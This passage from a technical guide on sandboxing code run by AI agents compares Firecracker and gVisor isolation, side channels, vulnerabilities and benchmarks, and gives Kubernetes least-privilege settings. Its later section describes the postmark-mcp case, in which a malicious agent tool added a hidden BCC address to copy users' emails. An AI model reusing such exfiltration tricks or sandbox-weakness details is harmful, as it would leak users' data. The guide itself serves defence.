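- It changes the root directory, so Firecracker sees only a small folder with its own program, a few control files and whatever that microVM needs, such as its disk image.
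- It puts Firecracker in control groups and in separate namespaces for processes and networks.
- It drops the administrator privileges that it needed for this setup.

The last layer is a seccomp filter. In the 2020 version, it allowed 24 system calls, with restrictions on the values passed to each, and 30 device-specific commands, 22 of them for KVM. According to Firecracker's seccomp page, Firecracker loads the filters itself and gives each type of thread its own. The threads that run the guest get theirs just before any guest code runs. Debug versions have no filters by default, so they are unsuitable for untrusted code.

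The project also recommends running each microVM under a different user account. If hostile code escapes one jail, ordinary file permissions should still keep it away from the other microVMs' files. An operator could easily miss these protections, because Firecracker's getting-started guide runs the program as root and leaves out the jailer for simplicity. The guide warns that its example isn't meant for production, but an operator who copies it will have a working microVM without one of its main protections.

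### The chart tool from boot to shutdown

An operator can put the whole setup in a configuration file instead of sending separate requests. For the chart tool, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "boot-source": {
    "kernel_image_path": "vmlinux",
    "boot_args": "reboot=k panic=1"
  },
  "drives": [
    {
      "drive_id": "rootfs",
      "path_on_host": "python.ext4",
      "is_root_device": true,
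      "is_read_only": true
    },
    {
      "drive_id": "job",
      "path_on_host": "job.ext4",
      "is_root_device": false,
      "is_read_only": false
    }
  ],
  "machine-config": { "vcpu_count": 1, "mem_size_mib": 256 }
}
```

The first disk holds Linux programs, Python and the charting library. It is read-only, so many microVMs could use the same file, though sharing files has a drawback discussed below under side channels. The second disk holds one customer's spreadsheet and has room for the finished chart. The file defines no network interface, so the guest has no network card.

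When the microVM starts, Firecracker loads the kernel straight into the guest's memory and KVM begins running it. The kernel finds its two disks and starts the first ordinary program, which starts the chart script. When the script opens `sales.xlsx`, the guest's kernel works out which blocks it needs and places a request in memory shared with Firecracker. Firecracker reads those blocks from `job.ext4` on the host and copies them into the guest.

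Writing the chart works the same way in reverse, except that the guest's kernel usually keeps new data in memory for a while before writing it to the disk. The script, or the program that started it, should therefore make sure the data has been written to the disk before the microVM stops. Otherwise the chart can be missing even though the script finished without an error.

The operator then has to get the chart out. Mounting `job.ext4` on the host would make the host's kernel interpret a file system that untrusted code may have altered, which is the exposure that the block device was meant to avoid. Lambda runs a small program in each guest that sends results over a network connection to a manager on the host. The chart tool could send its results over vsock instead, which doesn't need a network card.

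When the job is done, the guest issues a reboot command. Firecracker has no power management, so `reboot=k` tells the guest to signal through the keyboard controller, which makes Firecracker exit. If the script hangs, the operator can kill the Firecracker process from the host, which ends the guest immediately. Deleting `job.ext4` then removes the customer's data.

Lambda doesn't repeat all these steps for every call. Each microVM runs only one function and handles one call at a time, but Lambda keeps it for later calls to the same function, for up to 12 hours in the 2020 design. This reuse is reasonable when one customer owns the function and all its data. If the function is a chart tool that serves many users, anything one user's job leaves in memory or on disk could still be there for the next job. An operator who wants a fresh virtual machine for every job has to set that up.

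### The published figures

Agache and colleagues give three figures that people still often repeat: a microVM boots in under 125 milliseconds, it adds less than 5 MB of memory, and one host can create up to 150 microVMs per second. They measured the boot time and memory figures on a server with 48 processor cores and 384 GB of memory. In an older version of its *Specification*, the Firecracker project promises to meet those two figures, and it tests them whenever someone changes the code.

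| Figure | Test by Agache and colleagues | Promise in the older Firecracker specification |
|---|---|---|
| Boot in under 125 ms | 500 boots, one at a time, from the start of the VMM process to the guest's first program | At most 125 ms from the start request to the guest's first program |
| Under 5 MB of extra memory | About 3 MB: the VMM's private memory minus the memory set aside for the guest | At most 5 MiB for a guest with 2 processors and 256 MiB |
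| Up to 150 created per second | None described | None |

In April 2026, the project's FAQ still gave under 125 ms and under 5 MiB, so the first two figures seem to have held up as features were added. But they apply only under favourable conditions. The specification's boot time excludes starting the Firecracker process, which typically takes another 12 ms. The boot tests used a stripped-down kernel and no network card; a card would have added about 20 ms. Booting with Ubuntu's standard Linux kernel took an extra 900 ms, partly because it searched for old devices that Firecracker doesn't have.

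Boots also slow down slightly when many happen at once. With 50 simultaneous boots, 99% of preconfigured microVMs booted within 146 ms, and with 100, 99% booted within 153 ms. These results make the creation rate believable, although it was not tested directly, because 50 simultaneous boots of 146 ms each would come to more than 300 a second. That estimate leaves out the time to start and configure each Firecracker process.

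The memory figure covers only the VMM. The guest's kernel, Python and the spreadsheet all use the guest's 256 MB. But the host doesn't have to provide all of that at once. AWS has run Lambda on servers with as little as a tenth of the memory and processor time promised to guests.

The 2020 version of Firecracker had disk and network speeds well below what the hardware allowed. It managed about 13,000 small disk reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, and about 15 gigabits a second over a network connection that could carry 44. This would hardly affect a chart tool that reads one spreadsheet, but it could matter more for a coding agent that installs thousands of small files. The developers said at the time that they expected to improve disk performance.

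### Snapshots and identical clones

The 125 ms boot ends when the guest's first program starts. Python then has to start and load its charting library, which can easily take longer than the boot. The operator can avoid both delays with a snapshot, a saved copy of a running virtual machine that includes its memory, its disk and the state of its processor and devices. The operator starts the tool once, takes a snapshot when the tool is ready, and loads that snapshot for every job.

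According to AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control*, Lambda MicroVMs builds the customer's environment, starts the application and takes a snapshot. Every later launch resumes from that snapshot, with the application already running.

Microvms that start from the same snapshot can produce the same random numbers. Brooker (2022), one of Firecracker's designers, explains that these clones start with identical memory contents and even identical processor registers, which hold the values a processor is working on. Most programs get random numbers from a generator that calculates a sequence from a starting value, called a seed. If two clones have the same seed in memory, they produce the same sequence.

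Suppose the chart tool names each image with Python's `random` module, which sets its seed when it loads. If it loaded before the snapshot, two customers' jobs could choose the same "random" name, and one chart could overwrite the other in shared storage. The problem is more serious for encryption, because a customer who could see the random values in one clone might be able to predict another customer's keys. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), which Brooker co-wrote, lists secrets and nonces (values that a program must use only once) among the things that clones need to generate separately.

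Part of the solution is in the guest's kernel. When Firecracker loads a snapshot, it gives the guest a new random identifier through a feature called VMGenID and notifies the kernel, which immediately reseeds its own random number generator. Firecracker's page on clones says Linux has supported this since version 5.18 on some systems and 6.10 on others. Firecracker's notes for version 1.16.0, from June 2026, describe a wrong device ID that kept guests running Linux versions older than 6.10 from connecting to the feature properly. Those guests would have run normally, so an operator had little reason to notice the fault.

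Reseeding the kernel also doesn't reset random number generators inside programs that were already running, according to a talk abstract in FOSDEM's *#snapsafety*, so application developers have to handle those themselves. AWS's *Working with snapshots* advises them to create IDs and keys only after a microVM has started, and to use random number libraries that draw on the kernel's generator. AWS also supplies a modified version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for use with snapshots.

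A snapshot also copies everything else in memory, so an operator should take it before the tool loads any customer's spreadsheet or any password. The operator should take a new one after updating the software, because old snapshots still contain the old versions.

### Host settings against side channels

Like gVisor, Firecracker depends on other layers for protection against side-channel attacks. Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023) found that it adds no processor-level defences and relies on the host and guest kernels for them. Firecracker's developers largely accept this reliance. Their 2020 paper says that no single layer can stop all such attacks, and the project publishes recommended settings for the host.

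One of the main recommendations in Firecracker's guide to production hosts is to turn off simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets one processor core run two threads at once. With SMT on, two customers' programs could share the core's internal memory and affect each other's timing. AWS turned SMT off across the Lambda servers that run Firecracker. This altered the timing of some programs and exposed small bugs in AWS's own code and in a popular web library, so operators should test their tools after turning SMT off.

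Linux can save memory by keeping one copy of identical pages from different virtual machines, but the Firecracker project advises against this because timing differences can reveal what another virtual machine has in memory. It also advises turning off swap, the feature that moves memory to disk, and not sharing files between microVMs. Using one Python disk for every chart job conflicts with the advice on sharing files. An operator with strict requirements could give each customer a separate copy of the disk, but this would use more storage and memory.

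The host kernel's built-in protections against Spectre and similar flaws should also be turned on. For Rowhammer, an attack that disturbs neighbouring memory cells, the project recommends memory hardware that resists it. Many of these measures slow the system or cost money. AWS considers them necessary for a public cloud but accepts that others may skip some. Skipping some could be sensible for a company that runs only its own staff's chart jobs, but much less so for a service that runs strangers' code.

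### What still has to be trusted

Firecracker depends on KVM and the rest of the host's kernel. The designers used Linux for scheduling, memory, disk access and networking instead of writing their own versions. They admit that this increases the code they have to trust, but argue that the code is mature. They also cite research that found that only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used parts of the code, and say that in their experience a VMM mostly uses those parts. This is a good argument about the average bug, but a serious flaw in KVM could still defeat the whole design.

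Such flaws affect real services. In 2026, the training site iximiuz Labs suspended its course on Firecracker's jailer after a series of serious vulnerabilities in KVM and the Linux kernel. The course ran virtual machines inside other virtual machines, a feature the site turned off until it could restore it safely.

The guest's kernel also needs updates. A flaw such as Copy Fail would give hostile code control of the guest, though it would not by itself give control of the host. The code could then read everything in the guest and send requests directly to Firecracker's virtual devices.

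The most serious recent bug in those devices, CVE-2026-5747, is in the code that connects them to the guest through PCI, a standard way of attaching hardware. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it High, at 8.7 out of 10. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), Anthropic reported the flaw, versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fix it, and no AWS service was affected. PCI support is off by default, and operators who can't update can disable it if they have turned it on. The AWS bulletin classes the flaw as an out-of-bounds write, a type of memory error that Rust normally prevents but did not prevent here.

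Firecracker's release notes for version 1.14.4 list fixes for other device bugs. A bug in the random-number device could make Firecracker use too much of the host's memory, and one in the memory balloon could briefly stall the VMM. A third could leave a guest with access to memory that Firecracker treated as reclaimed. None of these devices was in the 2020 design, and neither was PCI support. This is good evidence for the designers' original view that a VMM should do as little as possible.

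The jailer has also had a flaw, CVE-2026-1386, in how it handled files on the host. Firecracker (2026) rated it Moderate, and versions 1.13.2 and 1.14.1 fix it. For operators who can't update, AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) recommends letting only trusted users open the jailer's folder. AWS's own services were already safe because they restricted access this way. Both bulletins also recommend that anyone with a modified copy of Firecracker add the fixes to it. A company that rents sandboxes may not know which version its provider runs and should ask.

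## gVisor and Firecracker compared by measurement

gVisor handles a tool's system calls in a kernel that runs as an ordinary program, while Firecracker gives each job a small virtual machine. Both designs take work away from the host's kernel, and both cost some speed. The two best-known studies of these effects date from 2019 and 2020. They are still useful for understanding where the costs come from, but both systems have changed so much since then that their figures are a poor guide to current performance.

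### How much of the host's kernel each system uses

In *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) compared ordinary Linux processes, Linux containers, gVisor and Firecracker on the same type of machine. They used lcov, a tool that records which lines of source code run and how often. In each setup they ran four simple workloads for ten minutes each: calculating prime numbers, streaming data over a network, allocating memory and writing files. To exclude Linux's background work, they also recorded an idle machine for ten minutes and counted a line only if it ran more often during a workload than on the idle machine.

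The tested kernel had about 806,000 lines. Across the four workloads, ordinary processes with no sandbox used 63,163 of them, Firecracker 77,392, containers 90,595 and gVisor 91,161. gVisor used about as much host kernel code as containers did, while Firecracker used about 15% less than containers but 23% more than ordinary processes.

This is surprising for two systems that have their own kernels. KVM is part of the explanation, because Firecracker always needs it and the researchers ran gVisor on its KVM platform. gVisor also used much of the same host code for networks and files as containers did. For example, its own network stack built the packets, but the host still had to check and forward them. Much of the additional code consisted of branches inside functions that ordinary processes also used.

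The systems differed far more in how often they used the kernel. In the memory test, containers called the kernel's main function for mapping memory more than a million times, gVisor 5,382 times and Firecracker 3,741 times. gVisor's Sentry asks the host for memory in 16 MB chunks, so a tool that requests 1 GB in tiny pieces causes only 64 requests to the host.

The line counts only partly measure security, because they show what harmless test programs used, not what hostile code could reach. Docker's default filter blocked only 44 of about 350 system calls, so an attacker in a container could have tried hundreds of calls that the tests never made. gVisor's filter allowed 53 calls and Firecracker's allowed 36. A script in a container also controls the values passed to the host's kernel, whereas in gVisor the Sentry controls them.

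Lines of code also differ in how likely they are to contain a bug, and simple benchmarks probably run mostly well-used code, where Firecracker's designers expect few bugs. The counts also leave out the Sentry and Firecracker themselves, either of which could have a serious flaw. Anjali and colleagues write that their tests give only "a hint as to the security of a system". Still, the tests are good evidence that both sandboxes rely on the host's kernel.

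### Which host calls they make today

In 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted the distinct system calls that each sandbox made on the host. When they loaded two large Python data libraries 100 times, an ordinary container used 62 distinct calls, gVisor 41 and Firecracker 13. Firecracker also used 13 for a trivial command, because the guest's kernel handles most of what a program does.

The system call filters of gVisor and Firecracker have grown since 2020. gVisor's now allows 84 calls and Firecracker's 55, although such counts vary with the version and settings. In 2020, Firecracker's designers reported 24 calls for it, while Anjali and colleagues reported 36. In 28 checks for leaks about the host machine, Firecracker revealed no facts, gVisor two and the container ten.

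The container results are close to a worst case. They come from Daytona, a sandbox product that starts its containers in privileged mode, which turns off Docker's default filter. An operator who keeps that filter would get better protection.

Overall, these measurements favour Firecracker, whose interface to the host is narrower. The exception is that gVisor undergoes continuous public fuzzing, while none of the three microVM products compared used an engine that does. A narrow interface leaves less code to attack, but it doesn't indicate how many bugs that code contains.

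### What gVisor cost in 2019

Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, measured where gVisor loses time. They took a simple system call that returns the current time and built three versions of it inside gVisor. The Sentry handled the first version itself, passed the second to the host's kernel, and sent a request to the Gofer for the third. On the KVM platform these took 0.63, 5.96 and 45.5 microseconds, compared with 0.29 in an ordinary container. The time taken by a system call in gVisor could therefore vary by a factor of 72, depending on which component handled it.

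gVisor slowed file opening the most. Opening and closing a file that the host held in memory took 2.4 microseconds in a container and 518 microseconds in gVisor, or 216 times as long, because each request went through the Gofer. The time fell to about 28 microseconds when the file was in the Sentry's own memory. Python opens many files as it loads libraries, so imports of nine popular packages usually took two to four times as long in gVisor as in a container. When the packages were in the Sentry's memory, gVisor was sometimes faster than the container.

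Start-up was already a minor cost. Creating and destroying a container took 1.12 seconds with gVisor on KVM and 1.01 seconds without it.

The 2020 study added speed tests of Firecracker. All the systems did pure calculation at about the same speed. On a network that could carry 10 gigabits a second, Firecracker nearly matched ordinary Linux, while gVisor reached only 0.8 gigabits a second. But a message's round trip to another machine took 371 microseconds with Firecracker, 319 with gVisor and 146 with neither. Firecracker also appeared to write files much faster than the host, but only because it did not force the data onto the disk. A power failure could therefore have destroyed files that had been reported as saved.

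### What has changed since then

gVisor's *Performance Guide* separates structural costs, which come from the design, from implementation costs, which better code can reduce. A lot of the file cost in 2019 turned out to be the second kind. According to Google Cloud, gVisor's developers rewrote the file system code and the way the Sentry talks to the Gofer. The second change alone shortened cold starts on App Engine, one of Google's hosting services, by more than 25% on average in August 2022. Directfs followed in 2023 and cut the cost of file operations further. The figure of 216 times is therefore history, and nobody should plan a service around it.

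The guide's measurements are out of date too. Junior (2026), in *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, asked gVisor's mailing list about a disk test in which gVisor ran five to six times faster than an ordinary container. Zach Koopmans replied for the project that the guide's results were about six years old and predated systrap. He also wrote of the new test that "something is wrong here". That seems likely, because a sandbox adds work. When a sandbox appears faster than the system beneath it, the operator should first check whether both tests reached the disk.

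The most direct recent comparison is *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025). Moore and Zenla work for Edera, which sells a competing sandbox, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they ran all the systems on one physical server and averaged five runs of each test. Starting a container from an image already on the machine took 572 ms in total with Docker, 684 ms with gVisor and 2,422 ms with Firecracker.

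Firecracker's measured startup time is about 19 times its advertised boot time of 125 ms. Moore and Zenla explain that the advertised figure covers only the virtual machine's boot, while theirs includes everything up to a running container. They also started Firecracker through firecracker-containerd, a project that makes it work with container software. The same setup ran a processor test at half the speed of the others, which they attribute to poor use of its four assigned processors. These results may therefore reflect the software around Firecracker as much as Firecracker itself.

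Once running, Firecracker was faster than gVisor at all three system calls tested. gVisor took at least one and a half times as long as Docker to compile the Linux kernel, which involves many file operations. Firecracker could not complete this test because firecracker-containerd could not supply enough memory. In a test of a small web server, Docker took 15 ms and gVisor 220 ms. Networking and frequent system calls evidently still add a lot of overhead in gVisor, even after years of improvement.

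That overhead matters less when the tool spends most of its time waiting. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes AI agents at a healthcare company, estimates that gVisor adds 2 to 5 ms to each new network connection and 20% to 40% to the time sequential file reads take. The agents' calls to a language model took 500 to 3,000 ms, so an extra 5 ms would add at most 1%. The estimates are rough and come from a single deployment, but the reasoning applies to most agents that wait on a model.

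### Start-up in a real service

Restoring from snapshots can help a service avoid many slow starts with both gVisor and Firecracker. In November 2026, the gVisor project reported that restoring a 2 GiB sandbox from a slow disk took 939 ms, down from 5,106 ms in an earlier version. Restoring took 71 ms when the snapshot was already in the host's memory, so by then the location of the data affected the total time more than the work of restoring it.

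Firecracker users have also found that downloading snapshots and copying disks can take far longer than a 125 ms boot. Vercel, a hosting company that runs sandboxes in microVMs, had snapshots of 200 MB to a few gigabytes, and downloading one could take tens of seconds. Fetching the pieces in parallel made downloads two to five times faster. Tensorlake, which also sells sandboxes built on Firecracker, points out that the standard version can't store just the changes to a disk, so each new sandbox needs a full copy. Copying a 100 GB disk image took the company 101 seconds.

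The other common remedy is to start sandboxes before anyone needs them. Agent Sandbox offers this for gVisor on Kubernetes, and AWS Lambda does it with Firecracker. Agache and colleagues calculate the pool size with Little's law, which says that the average number of items in a queue equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. A service that needs eight new microVMs a second, each taking 0.125 seconds to create, must keep one ready on average. If creation takes 2.42 seconds, as in Moore and Zenla's test, it needs about 19. Users notice no delay in either case, but the operator pays for the memory that the idle sandboxes use.

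### Working out the cost for one tool

An operator can estimate these overheads by hand. The calculation below uses Firecracker's published boot time of 125 ms. The other starting values are assumptions, which the operator should replace with measurements of the actual tool.

- **Start-up:** If the chart tool takes an assumed 2 seconds, a 125 ms boot adds about 6%. If a smaller tool takes an assumed 50 ms, the same boot adds 250%.
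- **System calls:** If gVisor adds an assumed 2 microseconds to each call and the script makes an assumed 20,000 calls, the total is 40 ms, or 2% of the chart tool's 2 seconds.
- **File operations:** If gVisor adds an assumed 10 microseconds to each operation and a coding agent performs an assumed 2 million of them, the total is 20 seconds.

A chart script probably makes fewer than the assumed 20,000 calls. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's test, an ordinary container made about 9,000 calls each time it loaded the two data libraries. The figure of 2 microseconds is between the extra time Young and colleagues measured when the Sentry handled a call itself (about 0.3 microseconds) and when it had to call the host (about 5.7 microseconds).

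The file estimate is much less certain. Using the 2019 measurement for opening and closing a file, about 516 extra microseconds, gives 17 minutes instead of 20 seconds. The overhead could be far lower if the files are in the Sentry's memory. Timing a real job first would therefore give a more reliable figure to anyone who plans to run builds or install packages in gVisor.

The same method gives a rough crossover point. In Moore and Zenla's test, Firecracker took about 1.74 seconds longer than gVisor to start. At an assumed 10 microseconds per file operation, gVisor would lose that advantage after about 174,000 operations. This estimate slightly favors Firecracker because it assumes that file operations inside Firecracker's guest take no time. But the chart tool is so far below the crossover, and a large software build so far above it, that a fairly big error would not change the conclusion.

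### Sandlock: the argument for using neither

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) argues that both systems are a poor fit for the short scripts that agents run on a programmer's own computer. An agent may run dozens of commands a minute, often without administrator rights, on a machine that holds the programmer's private keys and source code. The paper's alternative, also called Sandlock, sandboxes ordinary Linux processes using seccomp filters and Landlock, a kernel feature that lets a program give up access to files and network ports. A supervising process handles decisions that depend on what the script is doing, such as which website it is trying to contact.

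Sandlock added about 5 ms to the start of a trivial command on the test workstation. Docker took roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same command. Redis, a database that makes heavy use of system calls, ran as fast in Sandlock as outside it, within the normal variation between runs, but reached only about 76% of that speed in Docker. When Sandlock's supervisor had to approve network messages one by one, a short exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20, which is still far less time than a call to a language model takes.

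Wang and Zheng also list start-up times of about 100 ms for Firecracker and 200 ms for gVisor, but they benchmarked only Sandlock, Docker and plain Linux. Moore and Zenla measured much longer start-up times for both systems and found that gVisor started faster than Firecracker. The figures in the Sandlock paper are therefore weak evidence about either system, though Sandlock almost certainly does start much faster than both.

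Suppose an agent runs 30 scripts a minute. Starting a new microVM for each would add 3.75 seconds at 125 ms per boot, while Sandlock would add 0.15 seconds. An operator can get most of that saving by starting one microVM for the whole task and running all 30 scripts inside it. The scripts would then share a sandbox, which is reasonable if they belong to the same user and work on the same files.

The more serious problem is the shared kernel. A script in Sandlock still makes system calls to the host's kernel, which also enforces Landlock and the seccomp filter, so a flaw like Copy Fail could defeat all of these protections at once. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel vulnerabilities from their threat model and say that a microVM "remains the right answer" when hostile customers share a machine.

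Their argument therefore holds only for some untrusted code. Sandlock is a good defence against a script that deletes the wrong folder, reads a private key or contacts an unapproved server, but a weak one against an attacker with a kernel exploit. An operator who hasn't read the script can't easily rule that attacker out. On a personal computer, though, the realistic alternative to Sandlock may be no sandbox at all. Prasakis (2026, *SideKernel*) informally surveyed 68 users of AI coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. A light sandbox could easily prevent more harm than a strong one if people find the strong one too much trouble to use.

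Operators can also combine the two approaches by running Sandlock inside a microVM. The virtual machine would protect the host, and Sandlock would give each script its own limits, adding a few milliseconds. The guest may need a newer kernel, because Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later and the Firecracker guest that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested ran version 6.1.

### Choosing between them

The table below compares gVisor in its default configuration with Firecracker. The start-up times come from Moore and Zenla, who tested one server and one way of launching each system. The memory figures are not directly comparable, because gVisor's is a design target from around 2018 and Firecracker's excludes the guest's own memory.

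| | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A second kernel, confined as an ordinary host process | A virtual machine that the processor enforces, with a jailed process around it |
| Trusted code | The Sentry, the Gofer and the host's kernel | Firecracker, KVM and the rest of the host's kernel |
| Start-up of a full container | 684 ms | 2,422 ms, of which the boot itself can be under 125 ms |
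| Extra memory | About 15 MB by design | Under 5 MB, plus the guest's kernel and programs |
| File-heavy work | Slower, because the Sentry handles each operation | Usually faster, because the guest's kernel handles most operations |
| Compatibility | Most Linux programs, with some gaps | Nearly all Linux programs, on a real Linux kernel |
| Graphics processors | Supported, by passing requests to the host's driver | Not among its standard devices |
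| Hardware virtualisation | Not needed | Required |
| Visibility to monitors | The Sentry handles every system call, but the host's process list doesn't show the tool's processes | The host can see the virtual machine, but not the processes or system calls inside it |

gVisor's strongest advantage is that it gives each tool a separate kernel on almost any Linux machine, including a cheap rented virtual machine. It also works with the container software that many operators already use. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, say they chose gVisor mainly for these reasons and for easier use of graphics processors. In their comparison of more than 74,000 test cases, gVisor passed about as many as ordinary containers, which removes much of the old worry about compatibility.

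Their claim that microVMs must run on physical servers is too strong, because some clouds let customers run one virtual machine inside another, though this option is not available everywhere. Moore and Zenla note that a physical server from AWS costs more than $4 an hour, while the smallest virtual machine costs less than one cent. That comparison exaggerates the difference, since a physical server can hold many sandboxes, but a small service may not have enough work to fill a server.

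gVisor suits tools that run briefly or spend most of their time calculating or waiting for a model, as well as tools that need a graphics processor. It is a weaker choice for large software builds and busy web servers. The timing bugs that its slower system calls expose can be easy to avoid: Tan and colleagues fixed one unreliable build by running two of its steps separately.

The strongest reason to use Firecracker is its isolation. Hostile code that takes over the entire guest kernel must still escape a virtual machine whose host process normally uses only 13 different system calls. Tools run on a real Linux kernel, so they can use features that gVisor lacks, and file-heavy work doesn't incur extra overhead on every operation. Firecracker suits coding agents that install packages and compile software, and services that run strangers' code for many customers on the same machines. The operator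 needs suitable hardware and must build or buy software to prepare disks, manage snapshots and keep microVMs ready.

The chart tool would run well in either gVisor or Firecracker. If the operator already uses Kubernetes on rented virtual machines, gVisor is easier, and the chart would probably take only a fraction of a second longer. An operator with physical servers and unknown customers has better reason to choose Firecracker. A large service can also offer both kinds of sandbox. Modal, which rents out sandboxes for AI-generated code, uses gVisor for some environments and virtual machines for others. An operator could similarly send chart jobs to one and software builds to the other.

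## Least privilege inside the sandbox: files, network and credentials

In September 2025, the security company Koi found that a tool server called postmark-mcp was secretly copying users' emails to an outside address. AI agents used the server to send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package. According to Koi, the developer took code that Postmark had published and released it under the same name on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. The early versions worked as promised, but version 1.0.16 added one line that put the outside address in the blind copy (BCC) field, where other recipients couldn't see it.

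The scale of the theft is unclear. Koi's figure of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day is a guess based on 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News (2025) gives 1,643 downloads in total. This tool turned malicious after about two days, though Koi warns that a tool can behave well for months first. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to September 15 and the last to September 17. The code that Snyk reproduced adds the hidden address to ordinary emails but not to those made from a template. Copies already installed would have kept working after the developer deleted the package from npm.

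Even a perfect sandbox would not have stopped this theft, because the tool had to read each email, use a Postmark key and contact Postmark's servers to do its job, and it needed no other access to steal the messages. A list of approved network destinations would have failed too, because the tool sent its requests only to Postmark, whose servers then delivered the hidden copies. Blocking the attacker's domain at the edge of the user's network, as Snyk advised, would not have stopped the copies for the same reason.

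A check on recipients would have worked. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege should cover the details of each tool call, including the recipient, as well as which tools an agent can use. The agent asked for an email to one person, and the tool added the other address afterwards, so a check on the agent's request would have found nothing wrong. The operator needs to check the request that the tool sends to Postmark, using a program that the tool can't change. That program could compare the recipients with the ones the agent asked for or, if the tool only ever writes to staff, refuse any address outside the company.

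### The chart tool's permissions

Podala Narasimha gives an example of a hardened Kubernetes sandbox for running model-written code. The version below adapts it to the chart tool, with tighter limits:

```yaml
apiVersion: agents.x-k8s.io/v1alpha1
kind: Sandbox
metadata:
  name: chart-job-1
  namespace: chart-sandboxes
spec:
  podTemplate:
    spec:
      runtimeClassName: gvisor
      automountServiceAccountToken: false
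      containers:
      - name: chart
        image: registry.example/chart@sha256:<digest>
        securityContext:
          runAsUser: 1000
          runAsNonRoot: true
          readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
          allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
          capabilities:
            drop: ["ALL"]
          seccompProfile:
            type: RuntimeDefault
        resources:
          limits:
            cpu: "1"
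            memory: 512Mi
            ephemeral-storage: 128Mi
        volumeMounts:
        - name: work
          mountPath: /workspace
      volumes:
      - name: work
        emptyDir:
          sizeLimit: 128Mi
```

The image line identifies the container image by a hash of its contents, so the tool can't change until the operator approves a new version. Pinning postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would also have protected its users.

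The script runs as user 1000 instead of root. Root can change almost any file in a container, including the program that starts the job and collects the chart. In an ordinary container without its own user namespace, root is also root on the host, which makes an escape far more damaging. Dropping all capabilities removes the individual powers that make up root's privileges, such as changing network settings. Turning off privilege escalation stops the script from gaining new powers by starting a program that has them.

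Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* include these rules about users and privileges in their strictest profile, restricted. An operator can apply the profile to a whole namespace, and Kubernetes then won't start any container that breaks it. The profile doesn't require a read-only file system or resource limits, so an operator has to enforce those separately.

With a read-only file system, the script can't replace Python's libraries or leave a program behind for something else to run. It can write only to `/workspace`, where the operator puts the spreadsheet and collects the chart. This setting breaks some programs. For example, charting libraries often save a list of fonts in the user's home folder, so the operator may need to configure the library to use `/workspace` instead.

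By default, Kubernetes gives every container a service-account token, a key that identifies it to the software that runs the cluster. If the account has broad permissions, a hostile script could use the token to read other services' passwords or start new containers. The containerd flaws described earlier required permission to create containers, and such a token could supply it. The chart script doesn't use Kubernetes, so it doesn't need a token. Podala Narasimha also recommends giving accounts in the sandbox's namespace no permissions at all, so that a token left there by mistake would be nearly useless.

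### No network

The sandbox's description doesn't control its network access. In Kubernetes, that takes a separate network policy:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: no-network
  namespace: chart-sandboxes
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: ["Ingress", "Egress"]
```

The empty braces apply the policy to every sandbox in the namespace. The policy lists no exceptions, so it blocks all incoming connections and all egress (traffic leaving a sandbox). This keeps the spreadsheet inside the sandbox and stops a hostile script from downloading more code or probing other machines on the operator's network.

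Kubernetes accepts this policy even if the cluster's networking software doesn't enforce it. The chart tool would work normally either way, so the operator should test the policy by trying to open a connection from inside a sandbox.

### Resource limits and deletion

Limits on memory, processor time and disk space protect other programs on the host. The kernel normally kills a script that reaches its memory limit, but only slows down one that reaches its processor limit. Kubernetes removes a sandbox that uses too much disk space, but it checks only periodically, so a script that writes quickly can briefly exceed the limit.

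A processor limit keeps an endless loop from doing much harm to other jobs, but it doesn't end the loop, so the operator also needs a time limit, which Podala Narasimha's example lacks. For a job that normally takes 2 seconds, a limit of 30 seconds would be generous.

The example also has no limit on the number of processes. Kubernetes' *Process ID Limits And Reservations* warns that containers can easily use up the host's process IDs without reaching any other limit. The host may then be unable to start the programs that manage its containers. Operators set this limit on each machine rather than in the sandbox's description, so it is easy to forget. A limit of one would be too strict even for the chart tool, because Linux counts threads as well as processes and gVisor needs threads of its own. A limit of a few hundred would leave plenty of room and still stop a script that keeps starting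 copies of itself.

The host must also be able to supply the combined total of the limits. If 200 chart sandboxes may each use 512 MiB, together they could demand 100 GiB. Operators often accept some risk of running out because few jobs reach their limits at the same time, but one attacker could deliberately submit many jobs that do. Jobs that repeatedly hit their limits are also worth recording because they can be a warning sign.

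Finally, the operator should delete the sandbox after every job, so that no data or altered files reach the next customer's job. Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for each session, which makes sense for an agent that works with one user for an hour. The chart tool keeps no data between charts, so it can use a new sandbox for each one, ideally from a pool started in advance.

### Using a secret without holding it

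The chart tool needs no password or key, but many tools do. The malicious version of postmark-mcp read its Postmark key from an environment variable, a named value that a process receives when it starts. Tools commonly get keys this way, but every program in the sandbox can usually read the variable. As Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* points out, malicious code can copy the key and use it long after the sandbox has stopped.

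Keys also tend to end up in many places. *Caging the Agents* reports that an audit of nine AI agents at a healthcare company found 12 keys in one agent's shell settings. On two of the machines, every user account could read a file of stored credentials. The company fixed these problems the same day. But the auditor was an AI agent with remote access to all nine machines, which, according to the paper, made it the most valuable target in the group.

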